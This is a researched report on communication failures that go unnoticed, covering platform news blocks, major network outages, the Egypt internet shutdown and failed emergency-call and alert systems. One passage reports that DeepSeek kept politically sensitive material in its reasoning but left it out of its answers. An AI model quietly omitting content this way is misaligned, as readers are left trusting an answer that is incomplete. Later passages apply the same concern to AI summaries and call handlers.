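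Facebook called the blocking of government pages a mistake. In 2022, whistleblowers gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and alleged that the company had meant to cause disruption. The Star (2022) reported that Facebook already had a database of news publishers but used a new classifier instead. According to a document quoted in CorpWatch's *Whistleblowers Allege Facebook Deliberately Blocked Australian Emergency Services and Others*, a whole website counted as news if at least 60 percent of the content shared from it did. Employees also alleged that, after they reported errors, the company extended the block from half of its Australian users to all. According to Input, Facebook told the Journal that the documents showed it had intended to exempt government pages.

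The Star also reported that the documents suggested an effort to leave government pages out, so the evidence is mixed. A careless classifier and a deliberate show of force would have produced the same blank page. Outsiders have not established which it was, even with leaked documents and employees willing to talk.

The third case came in Canada, where Meta, Facebook's parent company, began blocking news on August 1, 2023, again over a law about paying publishers. About two weeks later, a wildfire forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, a city of some 20,000 people in the Northwest Territories. This time government pages kept working, but journalists' reports were blocked. Residents got around the block by posting screenshots of stories from Cabin Radio, a local news site. But a screenshot doesn't change when the reporter updates the story, so an old road closure notice can keep circulating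 after the road has opened.

Meta announced the Canadian block, so publishers and politicians knew about it from the start. But a year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that fewer than a quarter of Canadians knew Meta had blocked news. During the fires, politicians said the block was putting lives at risk. The screenshots show that it made information harder to share, but nobody seems to have shown that it delayed anyone's escape, and almost everyone got out of Yellowknife.

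### Ranked feeds and stubborn opinions

The strongest evidence against a broad fear of feed ranking comes from the 2020 US election. For about three months, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of thousands of users who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, led by the political scientist Andrew Guess, Facebook and Instagram showed some people the newest posts first instead of ranking them. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed.

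A second experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Their attitudes didn't measurably change either, but they knew less about recent news. In a crisis, that loss of knowledge matters more than the lack of change in attitudes. Reshared posts are a common way for news to travel beyond close friends.

Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. The experiments also changed individual users' feeds but not those of most of their friends. They therefore couldn't show what happens when a whole community sees less of something, which is what matters in models of collective action.

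Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), studied nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one moved some political opinions to the right, but switching back to a chronological feed had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new activist accounts, and they kept following them after ranking was turned off. This may help explain why turning ranking off in 2020 had so little effect. The ranked feed on X also showed fewer posts from traditional news organizations, which could matter in an emergency even if it doesn't change opinions.

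### When a language model moderates

Moderation software used to look mainly for particular words and links, but language models can classify posts by meaning. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that used a language model to score posts on X for hostility toward political opponents, then moved the hostile ones up or down in people's feeds. Over ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, this changed participants' feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the experiment worked without X's cooperation, which shows that a mediator can change what people see on a service without its operator knowing.

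In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people and found that the systems often disagreed about whether the same sentence was hateful. If they disagree as much about urgent messages, a warning that one app hides may appear in another app built on a different model. Two neighbors using those apps could then notice the difference by comparing what they received.

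Someone who clicks on a deleted post gets an error page and may become curious, but an AI answer with a fact left out still reads as complete. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning before its final answer. DeepSeek sometimes included material about government accountability and citizens organizing in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. Most summary tools don't show any reasoning, so readers can't make this comparison.

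### From public posts to private messages

The Facebook cases probably apply well to private messages. A rule written for one purpose, such as stopping spam, can catch emergency messages that look similar, and the people who wrote the rule may not have thought about emergencies. The Chinese studies apply more narrowly. They show that someone who controls a channel can remove messages that help people act together while leaving ordinary complaints alone, but not that any company does this to private mail in other countries.

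Deleting public posts does less damage because there are usually several copies of a warning. Suppose ten people post the same warning and a censor has an 80 percent chance of removing each post, the rate for posts about the Tibetan protests. If the removals are independent, all ten disappear only about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Readers may also see some of the posts before the censor removes them. A private warning may exist in only one copy, and a filter can stop it before anyone reads it. At the same rate, the filter would stop that warning 80 percent of the time.

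Outsiders can also check whether public posts have been removed. King and colleagues could download posts and check later whether they were still up, without anyone's permission. Outsiders can't do this with an inbox. The sender knows what was sent and the recipient knows what appeared, but usually only the company that runs the software could compare the two.

The WeChat researchers detected quiet suppression by controlling both ends of the conversation. As far as they could tell, the rules depended on the words in a message, so their results would apply to other mainland accounts too. Gmail's AI Inbox also considers whom the user writes to and who is in the user's contacts, and a new test account has no such history. A flood warning could therefore reach the top of the tester's inbox while the same warning sat unread far down the inbox of someone who lived beside the river.

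## What happens when a shared network fails?

When a whole network goes down, millions of people notice within minutes, whereas neither the sender nor the recipient is likely to notice when a filter hides a single message. Network outages also leave better records, because regulators demand explanations and companies often publish their own. These records describe what people lost, how engineers restored the network, and which services turned out to depend on the same equipment.

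### Facebook, October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp stopped working worldwide. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the outage at nearly six hours and the number of users at 3.5 billion. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* reports more than seven hours, possibly because services came back gradually.

The next day, Facebook (2021) explained the cause. A private network called the backbone connects the company's data centers. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to check the backbone's capacity, and the command disconnected the entire backbone. A bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through.

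A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If one of these servers can't reach the data centers, it stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet. When only one server has a problem, this sends traffic to a healthy one. This time all the servers lost contact at once and stopped advertising their locations, so other computers couldn't find them even though they were still running.

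Facebook's engineers normally make repairs over the network, but both the network and their separate emergency connection were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they use to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the data centers, where security designed to stop intruders slowed them down.

Users had less trouble finding an alternative. Pavel Durov, founder of the rival messaging app Telegram, said it gained more than 70 million users that day. They could switch easily because the internet itself still worked.

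### Rogers, July 2022

An outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, began at 4:58 a.m. on July 8, 2022, and lasted 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator. Because mobile phone, home phone and internet service all ran through the same core network, many customers lost all three together and had fewer ways to communicate. The outage also disrupted Interac, which handles electronic payments.

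Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to that core. While tidying up configuration files, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information one group of routers passed on. The excess flooded into the core routers, which had no overload limit and crashed within minutes.

Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk. After the first five phases went well, the company's risk-scoring algorithm changed the rating to low, so staff could make the change that caused the outage without laboratory testing or senior approval. But the success of those phases was poor evidence that the sixth would be safe, because it made a different kind of change. An office could make the same mistake by assuming that an AI mediator that has handled ordinary mail for a year will also work during its first flood.

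As at Facebook, the engineers depended on the network they had to fix. Their remote access ran through the failed core, and the operations center had no connection from another company. Staff also used Rogers phones and internet to talk to one another, so the company had to send its competitors' SIM cards to remote sites. The engineers couldn't read the routers' error logs at first, and the company had made several other changes that night, any of which might have been to blame. They took about 14 hours to find the change that caused the outage. Even people inside the company had trouble telling an accident from an attack, and early in the outage the chief technology officer warned two rival companies about possible cyberattacks.

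Customers knew their phones were dead, but some of the people who run emergency services didn't know what else had failed. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that carry 9-1-1 calls. Pelmorex, which distributes Canada's public warnings, heard about the outage from the news and contacted Rogers at 9:25 a.m. About 15 minutes later, Pelmorex sent an alert for Langham, Saskatchewan. Rogers's alert platform received it, but Rogers was still checking whether the alert had reached any phones. Rogers didn't tell Pelmorex until 11:19 that alerts to Rogers wireless customers would fail. Until then, an agency could have issued a warning and reasonably assumed it was reaching everyone.

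### AT&T, February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on February 22, 2024, an AT&T employee connected misconfigured equipment that no colleague had reviewed. Three minutes later the network went into "protect mode," disconnecting every phone to stop the error from spreading.

Engineers reversed the change in about two hours, but the outage lasted at least 12 because millions of phones tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the system that registers them. The FCC, the US communications regulator, lists more than 125 million affected devices, 92 million blocked voice calls and 25,000 blocked calls to 911 in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. One person redialing could account for several of the blocked calls.

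AT&T restored FirstNet, its service for police, firefighters and other responders, by 5 a.m. but did not notify FirstNet customers of the outage until 5:53. At 7:05 it suggested that the public use Wi-Fi calling, but some people reportedly got an error message when they tried to turn it on.

AT&T's 4G equipment could still broadcast public warnings throughout the outage, and it sent six, the first 11 minutes after calls stopped. At Rogers, alerts never reached the phone masts. Whether cell broadcast works during an outage therefore depends on which part of the network has failed. An emergency manager can't assume it will work just because it doesn't use phone numbers.

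### Which services shared a cause?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, many of them well known. A fault in northern Virginia disrupted a large number of these companies for about fourteen and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the program that updates address records for DynamoDB, a database service.

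Amazon runs three copies of that program in separate locations so that one can fail without harm. That night, one copy was running very late. It had checked that its list of addresses was the newest, but another copy saved a newer list before the late copy saved its own. The late copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and the other copy deleted the old list as out of date, leaving no addresses. Running the copies in separate locations did not prevent a common-cause failure, because they all wrote to the same record.

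Other Amazon services relied on the database, so they failed too. People phoning companies that use Amazon's call-center software got busy tones, error messages or silence. Amazon's customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. Some of Amazon's repair tools were also down until engineers found a temporary fix. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the messaging app Signal was out for hours. People who had moved from WhatsApp to Signal after 2021 to avoid depending on Facebook probably didn't know that Signal depended on Amazon.

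Dependence on electricity is even more common. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel concluded that many factors combined to cause the blackout, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how the internet depends on the grid, reports that data centers in both countries kept running on backup power. Traffic at four major internet exchanges, where networks pass data to one another, still fell by 33 to 70 percent. The blackout also disrupted networks in Morocco and Angola, which depended on connections through the peninsula.

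Part of that drop presumably came from homes and offices where the router had no power. A company with generators in its data center still can't reach a customer whose equipment is off. Many people got their news that day from battery-powered and car radios.

AI assistants have had large outages too. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours. OpenAI said a routine operating-system update had cut many of its servers off from the network. The fault also affected the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models, so products with different names and owners had problems on the same day.

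On November 18, 2025, many users couldn't reach ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or the social network X for about three hours. All three relied on Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and screens their visitors. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software, and the software crashed because the file exceeded a built-in limit. Although ChatGPT and Claude use different AI models, anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

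Most people use these assistants to ask questions or do work, and they could do something else until service returned. Nobody seems to have studied how an outage affects people who have stopped reading their own inbox, though those who still remember their password could presumably start reading it again.

### Egypt without the internet

In January 2011, Egypt's government deliberately caused an obvious network failure. After three days of protests against President Hosni Mubarak, it shut down the internet and mobile phone networks early on Friday, January 28. The protests grew and spread that day. By 6 p.m. protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the army took over from the police. Mubarak left office two weeks later.

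Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown helped the protesters. He builds on threshold models, in which people act once enough others have. Slee (2011), describing a 2011 version of the work, explains that people in Hassanpour's model become more willing to protest as more of their contacts do. A large network can hold them back, because most of their contacts may be at home.

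Suppose a woman will join a protest if half the people she can observe have joined. Online she follows 20 people, of whom 4 are protesting, so she stays in. When the internet goes down, she can observe only the four neighbors on her street. Two of them are marching, so she goes out. On the next street, where all the neighbors have stayed in, the same shutdown keeps people at home. The model therefore predicts that protests will break up into local clusters, but not necessarily that more people will protest overall.

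Hassanpour's main evidence is the pattern of protests in Cairo. Until January 28 they had centered on Tahrir Square, but that day eight took place in different parts of the city. An observer from Human Rights Watch said the police faced "too many protests in too many places." Hassanpour also used dozens of organizers' emails to compare that day with January 25, when the networks still worked. He suggests that the shutdown angered people who had no interest in politics, made everyone rely more on face-to-face contact, and left the protests without a single center.

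Some participants described much the same thing when Narco News interviewed them in Cairo, weeks after Mubarak fell, for *The Day the Internet Died* (2012). Aalam Wassef, a blogger, said people were "squeezed out of their homes" because they had no access to information. Mahitab El Gilhany, a student, said people went out to look for children, husbands or fiancées they could no longer phone. These reasons are believable, but they come from people who took part, and those who stayed at home might have given a different account.

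The main objection is that January 28 would have brought large protests even without the shutdown. Political groups had already called a protest for that Friday, according to Masaar's *Disconnecting internet all over Egypt*, and the news agency IPS reported that it was planned nationwide after Friday prayers. Prayers alone would have gathered people at mosques all over Cairo. The day before, the Muslim Brotherhood ordered all its members to take part in the main squares of their towns. Marwa Farouk, a lawyer interviewed by Narco News, said her movement had expected the shutdown and arranged the night before for groups to meet in separate places. The eight protests may have resulted from planning as much as from the shutdown, and there is no way to check what would have happened in Cairo that day if phones had worked.

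Slee took the argument seriously but wasn't convinced by it, and thought Hassanpour's survey of earlier revolutions didn't settle the matter.

Research on India has better comparisons. Schiller's *Disconnecting Dissent* compared subdistricts that lost the internet with others that the authorities had meant to cut off but that still picked up signals from neighboring districts, and found that the shutdowns increased riots. Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* found that people turned from peaceful protest to violence, which needs less coordination, though the effect on peaceful protest was very inconsistent. So cutting people off doesn't reliably keep them at home, but it may well make organized action harder. That is a warning for crisis response, because an evacuation, like a planned march, depends on coordination.

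In Cairo, a pediatrician named Nadia Banhassi lost the rest of her group when the phones stopped working, but found some of them at the next agreed meeting point. Families and rescue teams could also agree on meeting points before a flood, at no cost.

### When a failed system still seems to work

People in these outages had a reason to look for another channel because the usual one had obviously stopped working. Similarly, backup systems often take over only when the main system stops responding. Several of these backups failed because the main system still gave some response.

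Rogers' phone masts kept transmitting while the core network behind them was down. Many Rogers phones stayed on the network because they still had a signal. Without one, they would have looked for another company's network to make an emergency call. Some newer phones switched anyway, and some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly recovered.

When AT&T's network failed, customers whose phones had dropped into emergency-only mode could reach 911 through another company's mast but not, the FCC found, through AT&T's. They had little way of knowing whether their phone had connected to an AT&T mast.

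The clearest case is Amazon's support site, which moved to another region as planned when the database failed. Amazon had also designed the site to bypass its account system if that system didn't respond. But the account system did respond, and it wrongly returned that legitimate customers had no access, so the site blocked them.

One faulty file caused both kinds of failure in Cloudflare's outage. By the company's account, its newer software crashed and visitors saw error pages. Its older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them as likely bots. Websites that blocked bots then turned away real people, while to their owners the sites seemed to be working normally with less traffic than usual.

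An AI mediator could easily fail in the second way, such as by producing a normal-looking summary that omits the evacuation order. Neither the sender nor the reader would have reason to suspect a problem. Rogers said that customers may have redialed 9-1-1 when calls failed, but people rarely resend a message that seems to have arrived.

This evidence supports the view that people and machines switch channels more readily after a loud failure, but it doesn't measure how much more. The outages were accidents of very different sizes, and researchers had no matching quiet failures in which to count who switched. Loud failures also cause harm, including the 25,000 blocked calls. During the Rogers outage, many people knew their phone was dead but had no other way to call for help.

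A quiet failure could still do more damage than a total outage. Twelve hours is about 0.14 percent of a year, so if urgent messages are spread evenly over the year, a filter that hides 1 percent of them loses about seven times as many as a 12-hour outage. The outage would be worse on the day of a flood, when it would block every message at once, but the filter would hide some messages during every flood.

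The reporting rules also make an outage more likely to be found than a faulty filter. American wireless companies must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and passes a threshold, such as 900,000 lost user minutes. The rules cover failures to make or keep a connection. With a faulty filter, everyone could still connect, so the same loss would probably not count as an outage, even if a phone company ran the filter and knew about the fault.

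## How do emergency calls and public warnings fail unnoticed?

Emergency calls and official alerts get more protection than almost any other message. The law requires phone companies to carry emergency calls, operators keep spare equipment ready, and staff watch for trouble all night. These systems have still failed for hours before the people in charge understood the problem. Later inquiries attributed the failures to ordinary software and procedures, not AI. The cases are useful here because software already makes most of the decisions in these systems, and the inquiries record which warning signs people overlooked.

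### From phone to call-taker

A 911 call in the United States goes through several steps before help sets out:

1. The phone picks a network. It tries its owner's phone company first and should switch to another company's network if that one is unavailable.
2. The network recognizes the number and hands the call to a 911 routing service.
3. Routing software looks up where the caller is and which call center covers that place.
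4. The software reserves a line to the center and connects the call.
5. A call-taker answers, and the center's computer looks up the caller's number and location.
6. The call-taker works out what is wrong and sends help or passes the call to someone who can.

Software makes every decision in the first four steps, often far from the caller. Washington State once had about ten routers of its own, according to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014). By 2014, a 911 call from Seattle traveled to Colorado or Florida and back. This was cheaper, but more equipment had to work for each call to get through.

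In Britain, every 999 call first reaches an operator at the phone company BT, who asks which service the caller needs and transfers the call to one of 144 control rooms. The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) notes that BT also screens out about 30 percent of calls, such as misdials and repeats. Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, does a similar job for the country's emergency number, 000 ("Triple Zero").

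### From agency to phone

People make most of the decisions about an American phone alert at the start. An official writes the message or picks a template, draws the area on a map and chooses the channels, using software that their agency usually buys from a private company. The federal alerting system checks that the agency is authorized to send alerts, then passes the message to phone companies and broadcasters. The phone companies' software works out which cell towers cover the area. Each phone then checks its owner's settings, and newer phones also check whether they are inside the area.

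The federal system cannot verify that an alert is true. Cell broadcast is one-way, so the official who sends an alert also gets no count of the phones that displayed it. A sign-up service such as CodeRED instead contacts people from a list, so it reaches only those whose details are still correct.

### A counter runs out, April 2014

Just before midnight Pacific time on April 9, 2014, a routing center in Englewood, Colorado, stopped connecting 911 calls to 81 call centers in seven states. Its owner, Intrado, used software that numbered each call when it reserved a line, and the programmers had set a maximum number. IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* puts that maximum at 40 million. Once the counter reached it, the software could no longer reserve the older type of line that these centers used, and callers heard a fast busy signal. More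 than 6,600 calls failed over the next six hours, though apparently nobody died as a result.

The first alarms came an hour later. Several thousand followed, but a default setting ranked them as minor, and the monitoring system grouped them into a summary. Intrado had a second routing center in Miami that could have taken the calls immediately. Because of the low ranking, the system didn't switch the calls there automatically. Staff switched them by hand only at about 6 a.m., after spending part of the night on an unrelated outage in Oregon, and service returned almost at once.

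Call centers noticed the problem before Intrado did. They complained to CenturyLink, the phone company that had hired Intrado, and several spent half an hour on hold. CenturyLink says it alerted Intrado at 12:58 a.m., but according to its own timeline, Intrado understood the scale of the problem at around 2 a.m. The usual remedy, sending calls to a neighboring center, wouldn't have helped because the neighbors generally depended on Englewood too.

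Officials in the rural California counties that Verizon Business served did not learn that their callers had been cut off until FCC investigators contacted them, in some cases apparently four months later. This is less surprising for centers that get few calls. If a center averages two calls an hour at night, and they arrive at random, it will go a full hour without one about 14 percent of the time (e⁻²). The silence would have to last about three and a half hours before the probability of it happening by chance fell to one in a thousand. A center averaging 60 calls an hour would reach that point in about seven minutes.

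One company, TCS, did catch the fault automatically. It supplied routing instructions for Comcast's phone customers and could see whether each instruction led to a location lookup by a call center. An alarm went off when there were far fewer lookups than instructions. TCS told Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies diverted those calls to a separate center. TCS could detect the failure without knowing what had broken in Colorado because it only had to compare the two counts. Intrado later added a similar alarm.

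### Britain's 999 service, June 2023

BT Group runs the UK's 999 service on three clusters of equipment, each able to carry every 999 call in the country. At 6:24 a.m. on Sunday, June 25, 2023, its operators found that some calls were cutting off during transfer. A software fault had affected one cluster, but no alarm showed which. At 7:31 engineers tried to move the whole service to a backup system. The procedure was so complicated that the attempt failed, and they took 15 minutes to realize this. They then brought one cluster back into service, which turned out to be the faulty one.

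For 79 minutes, nobody in the country could get through to 999. A partial failure had become a total one because engineers had to repair the system without knowing which part was broken. The backup took over at 8:50 a.m. It could connect calls but didn't pass on callers' locations automatically, so every call took longer until the main system was fully back at 4:56 p.m.

In the first hour, control room staff could phone back the people who had been cut off. Once the failure was total, the control rooms saw a sharp drop in calls. BT emailed them at 8:01 a.m., 97 minutes after its operators first noticed a problem. The government heard of the problem from third parties before BT formally notified it at 9:45 a.m. Until a national statement was issued at about 3:45 p.m., the public relied on BT, the press and regional services, some of which suggested calling the non-emergency numbers 101 and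 111. That advice was no use in some places, including Northern Ireland, and the fire service and coastguard had no alternative number. The UK government knew of no confirmed serious harm.

Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) ended with a £17.5 million fine. The regulator objected more to BT's poor preparation for a software fault than to the fault itself. BT's backup, for example, had too little capacity and too few functions.

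### Optus, September 2025

Early on September 18, 2025, Nokia engineers working for the Australian phone company Optus were upgrading 18 firewalls, the equipment that controls what traffic may enter a network. The first 15 upgrades had gone well. Before the sixteenth, an engineer with doubts about the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody had diverted the traffic that went through it. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of Triple Zero calls failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

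Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by a software reliability specialist, discusses the independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. Alarms went off at both Optus and Nokia. Nokia's staff assumed that the upgrade itself had set theirs off, and Optus's staff asked Nokia about it but did not investigate further. The engineers who checked the finished work missed the rising rate of failed calls. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure.

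National figures suggest that such a failure can be hard to see in call totals. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025, or about 23,000 in an average 14 hours. The roughly 450 failed calls were about 2 percent of that. The percentage drop in Optus's own total would have been larger, because Optus carries only some of the country's calls, but it was spread over a night and a morning, when call numbers vary a good deal anyway.

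As a last safeguard, the phones should have switched to another company's network. Most didn't, just as many Rogers phones had stayed on a failed network in 2022. Schott found one notable difference between Optus and its rivals. Optus had cut the time its network kept trying an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, to help a Google phone that had trouble redialing. The rivals' settings may range from 150 to 600 seconds. Optus has since gone back to 600, but TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, described the failure to switch networks as unresolved when the review came out.

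Customers and the industry's complaints ombudsman told Optus that Triple Zero wasn't working, but the company did not act on the warnings immediately. It notified the government at 2:45 p.m. and added seven minutes later that the problem was over and might have affected up to ten calls. The government learned the real scale the following afternoon, according to *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* by Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department.

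Chisholm linked three deaths to the outage, while Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* puts the initial count at four. Such a link usually means that someone called, the call failed, and a person died. Whether an ambulance would have saved that person is much harder to establish than whether the call connected, and requires a medical investigation.

Schott listed ten mistakes and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the upgrade followed a procedure that three colleagues had reviewed, and that Schott never explains why they chose an unsuitable one.

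The objection is good. Telling engineers to take more care does little if the approved procedure is wrong, and this engineer's extra caution cut off the calls.

Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. The government gave legal powers to the Triple Zero Custodian, an office that oversees the whole chain from phone to ambulance, and a new industry code requires regular testing of phones and networks. Phone companies also had to publish registers of their outages by the end of June 2026. In July the regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches.

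The same month, a national Telstra outage affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that in September a Senate inquiry asked the government to consider taking Triple Zero away from Telstra. It is too early to tell whether the reforms have made unnoticed failures easier to find.

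### Hawaii's false alarm, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency had been running a drill. The recording that started it included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill," and the officer on duty sent a real alert. The software didn't require a second officer to confirm the alert.

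Everyone noticed the alert, but the correction was slow. The military confirmed within three minutes that there was no threat, according to the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Urging the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency to Improve Its Management*. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency posted a correction on social media after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send one through the alert systems. For the 25 minutes in between, people who had only the alert on their phone could not know they were safe, even though the agency had already said so online.

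Part of the delay came from uncertainty about the rules. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that officials twice contacted FEMA, the federal emergency agency, for help, although they didn't need its approval. Hawaii then adopted a two-person rule. AP's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* reported that federal inspectors also recommended that alert software let officials preview and cancel messages.

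### Los Angeles and CodeRED, 2025

Los Angeles County sent one warning too late and another to far too many people within three days. The Eaton Fire began on the evening of January 7, 2025. Western Altadena, where nearly all of its victims died, got no evacuation order until about 3:25 the next morning, some nine hours later. Residents there could easily have taken the county's silence as reassurance, especially since neighborhoods to the east had received orders much earlier.

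On January 9, a warning meant for people near one fire went to the whole county, which has about 10 million residents. A congressional inquiry found that officials had drawn the correct area for the warning, but it apparently never reached the federal system, perhaps because of a network problem. The software didn't clearly show them that the area was missing. Over the next few days, people received stray repeats of alerts, which gave them a reason to distrust real ones while the fires were still burning.

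In November 2025, criminals attacked CodeRED with ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. Local governments across the United States lost the service, and many had to rely on federal phone alerts, social media and door-to-door visits instead. Its owner, Crisis24, abandoned the old system and moved customers to a new one, using data from a March 31 backup.

This failure was obvious to the agencies, but residents could easily miss that the restored list left out anyone who had signed up after March. Someone who registered in July because of the Texas flood would have had good reason to think they were still covered, unless they heard that they had to sign up again.

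### The cases compared

| Case | Cause | Duration | Calls or people affected | How people found out | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 911, 2014 | A counter reached its limit | Up to 6 hours | More than 6,600 calls | Call centers complained | Miami routing center, unused until staff switched by hand |
| Britain's 999, 2023 | Software fault, then a failed switch to the backup | 10.5 hours, including 79 minutes with no service | Nearly 14,000 call attempts | Operators heard calls cut off | Slower system without automatic locations |
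| Optus, 2025 | Firewall isolated without diverting emergency calls | Almost 14 hours | About 450 failed calls | Customers complained | Other companies' networks, which most calls didn't reach |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Officer mistook a drill for an attack | 38 minutes until the correction on phones | The whole state | At once | Social media, after 13 minutes |
| Los Angeles, late order | Under dispute; slow decisions during a fast-moving fire | About 9 hours from the fire's start | Western Altadena | Residents saw the fire | Door-to-door warnings |
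| Los Angeles, mistaken alert | The chosen area didn't reach the federal system | Corrected the same day; stray repeats for days | About 10 million people | At once | A corrected alert |
| CodeRED, 2025 | Ransomware | Weeks for some agencies | Local governments in many states | The service stopped | Federal alerts, social media, door-to-door visits |

### Do partial failures last longer?

The overall durations of these outages don't show that partial failures last longer than total ones, even though the services that still work can make a partial failure harder to notice. Optus's partial failure lasted almost 14 hours, but its nationwide outage in November 2023 lasted up to 12. The Rogers outage, which nobody could miss, took 26 hours to fix, while the 2014 fault took six.

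The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the time before anyone who can fix the problem realizes there is one. In the obvious outages, this time was short, and engineers spent most of each outage on repairs. At Optus in 2025, nearly all of the 14 hours passed before the company understood what was happening. The 2014 outage ended almost as soon as staff switched to Miami. Partial failures may be quicker to repair because much of the system still works, which makes the delay in noticing them harder to excuse.

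Britain's 999 failure was partial at first and set off no alarms, but operators noticed it in the first minute because they were on the line when each call cut off. They told BT's network team 16 minutes later. In the other two cases, the calls were lost before they reached any staff, so only the callers could tell.

A failure that goes unnoticed for longer isn't necessarily more harmful. About 2,700 emergency calls failed in Optus's 2023 outage, roughly six times as many as in its 2025 outage, because the earlier one affected the whole country. The first estimate for 2023 was 228, according to *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024).

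First estimates were too low in the other cases as well. The 2014 count rose from about 4,300 calls to more than 6,600. The British government counted 9,641 callers who couldn't get through, and Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call handling failures* (2024) later put the number at 12,392. The Optus count rose from ten calls to about 450. A system that fails to connect a call may also fail to record it properly, so an early count is probably best read as a minimum.

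### The failures nobody investigated

These cases are famous because they affected millions of people, involved deaths or frightened a whole state, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often such systems fail or how long a typical failure lasts. Small faults that someone fixes in ten minutes rarely lead to an inquiry, which makes failures look longer than they are. Failures also look easier to discover than they are, because nobody can investigate a fault that was never found.

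A less well-known case suggests what kind of failure may go unnoticed. On September 24, 2025, six days after the Optus outage began, someone in Wentworth Falls, New South Wales, tried to call Triple Zero on a Samsung phone and couldn't get through. The phone company had detected no outage. A person had died, but officials could not establish whether the call came before or after the death. Because the failed call might point to a wider problem with handsets, they asked further questions, which led to the discovery that some older Samsung phones might fail to make emergency calls when only the Vodafone network was available. About 49,000 of these phones couldn't be fixed with an update, according to the Triple Zero Custodian's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026).

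No one would have noticed when the fault began, and it appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions. It might have stayed hidden for years if officials had treated the call as a one-off.

Backups can hide faults in the same way, because nobody depends on them until the main system fails. Ofcom's *KCOM fined £900,000 for emergency-call failure* reports that the British phone company KCOM discovered after a flood that its backup routes for emergency calls all relied on the same flooded telephone exchange in York. The routes were therefore vulnerable to a common-cause failure before the flood happened.

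### What would an AI call handler change?

AI already answers non-emergency lines at some American call centers, and in New Orleans it takes a narrow class of 911 calls. If it did the work of BT's operators, the usual measures of whether the service is working would become less informative. BT has to answer 95 percent of calls within five seconds, and an AI system could meet that target all year while sending some callers to the wrong control room or taking down the wrong address. Those callers would probably wait for the help a calm voice had promised them, instead of trying something else as they would after a busy signal.

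Using AI to screen calls would be particularly risky. BT's operators passed on roughly 24.5 million calls in 2022. If an AI system wrongly dismissed one in 1,000 genuine calls as a misdial or a repeat, about 24,500 calls a year would not reach the emergency services, far more than failed in the 2023 outage. Human operators must also dismiss some genuine calls, so the AI's error rate should be compared with theirs. But human operators make different mistakes from one another, so a caller who redials may reach someone who understands them, whereas every copy of an AI model may misinterpret the same accent.

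Replacing the operators with AI could also remove the people who noticed the 2023 fault. An AI system could report cut-off calls faster than they did, but only if its designers had set it up to treat a failed transfer as a problem. Otherwise it might take the next call without reporting the failure.

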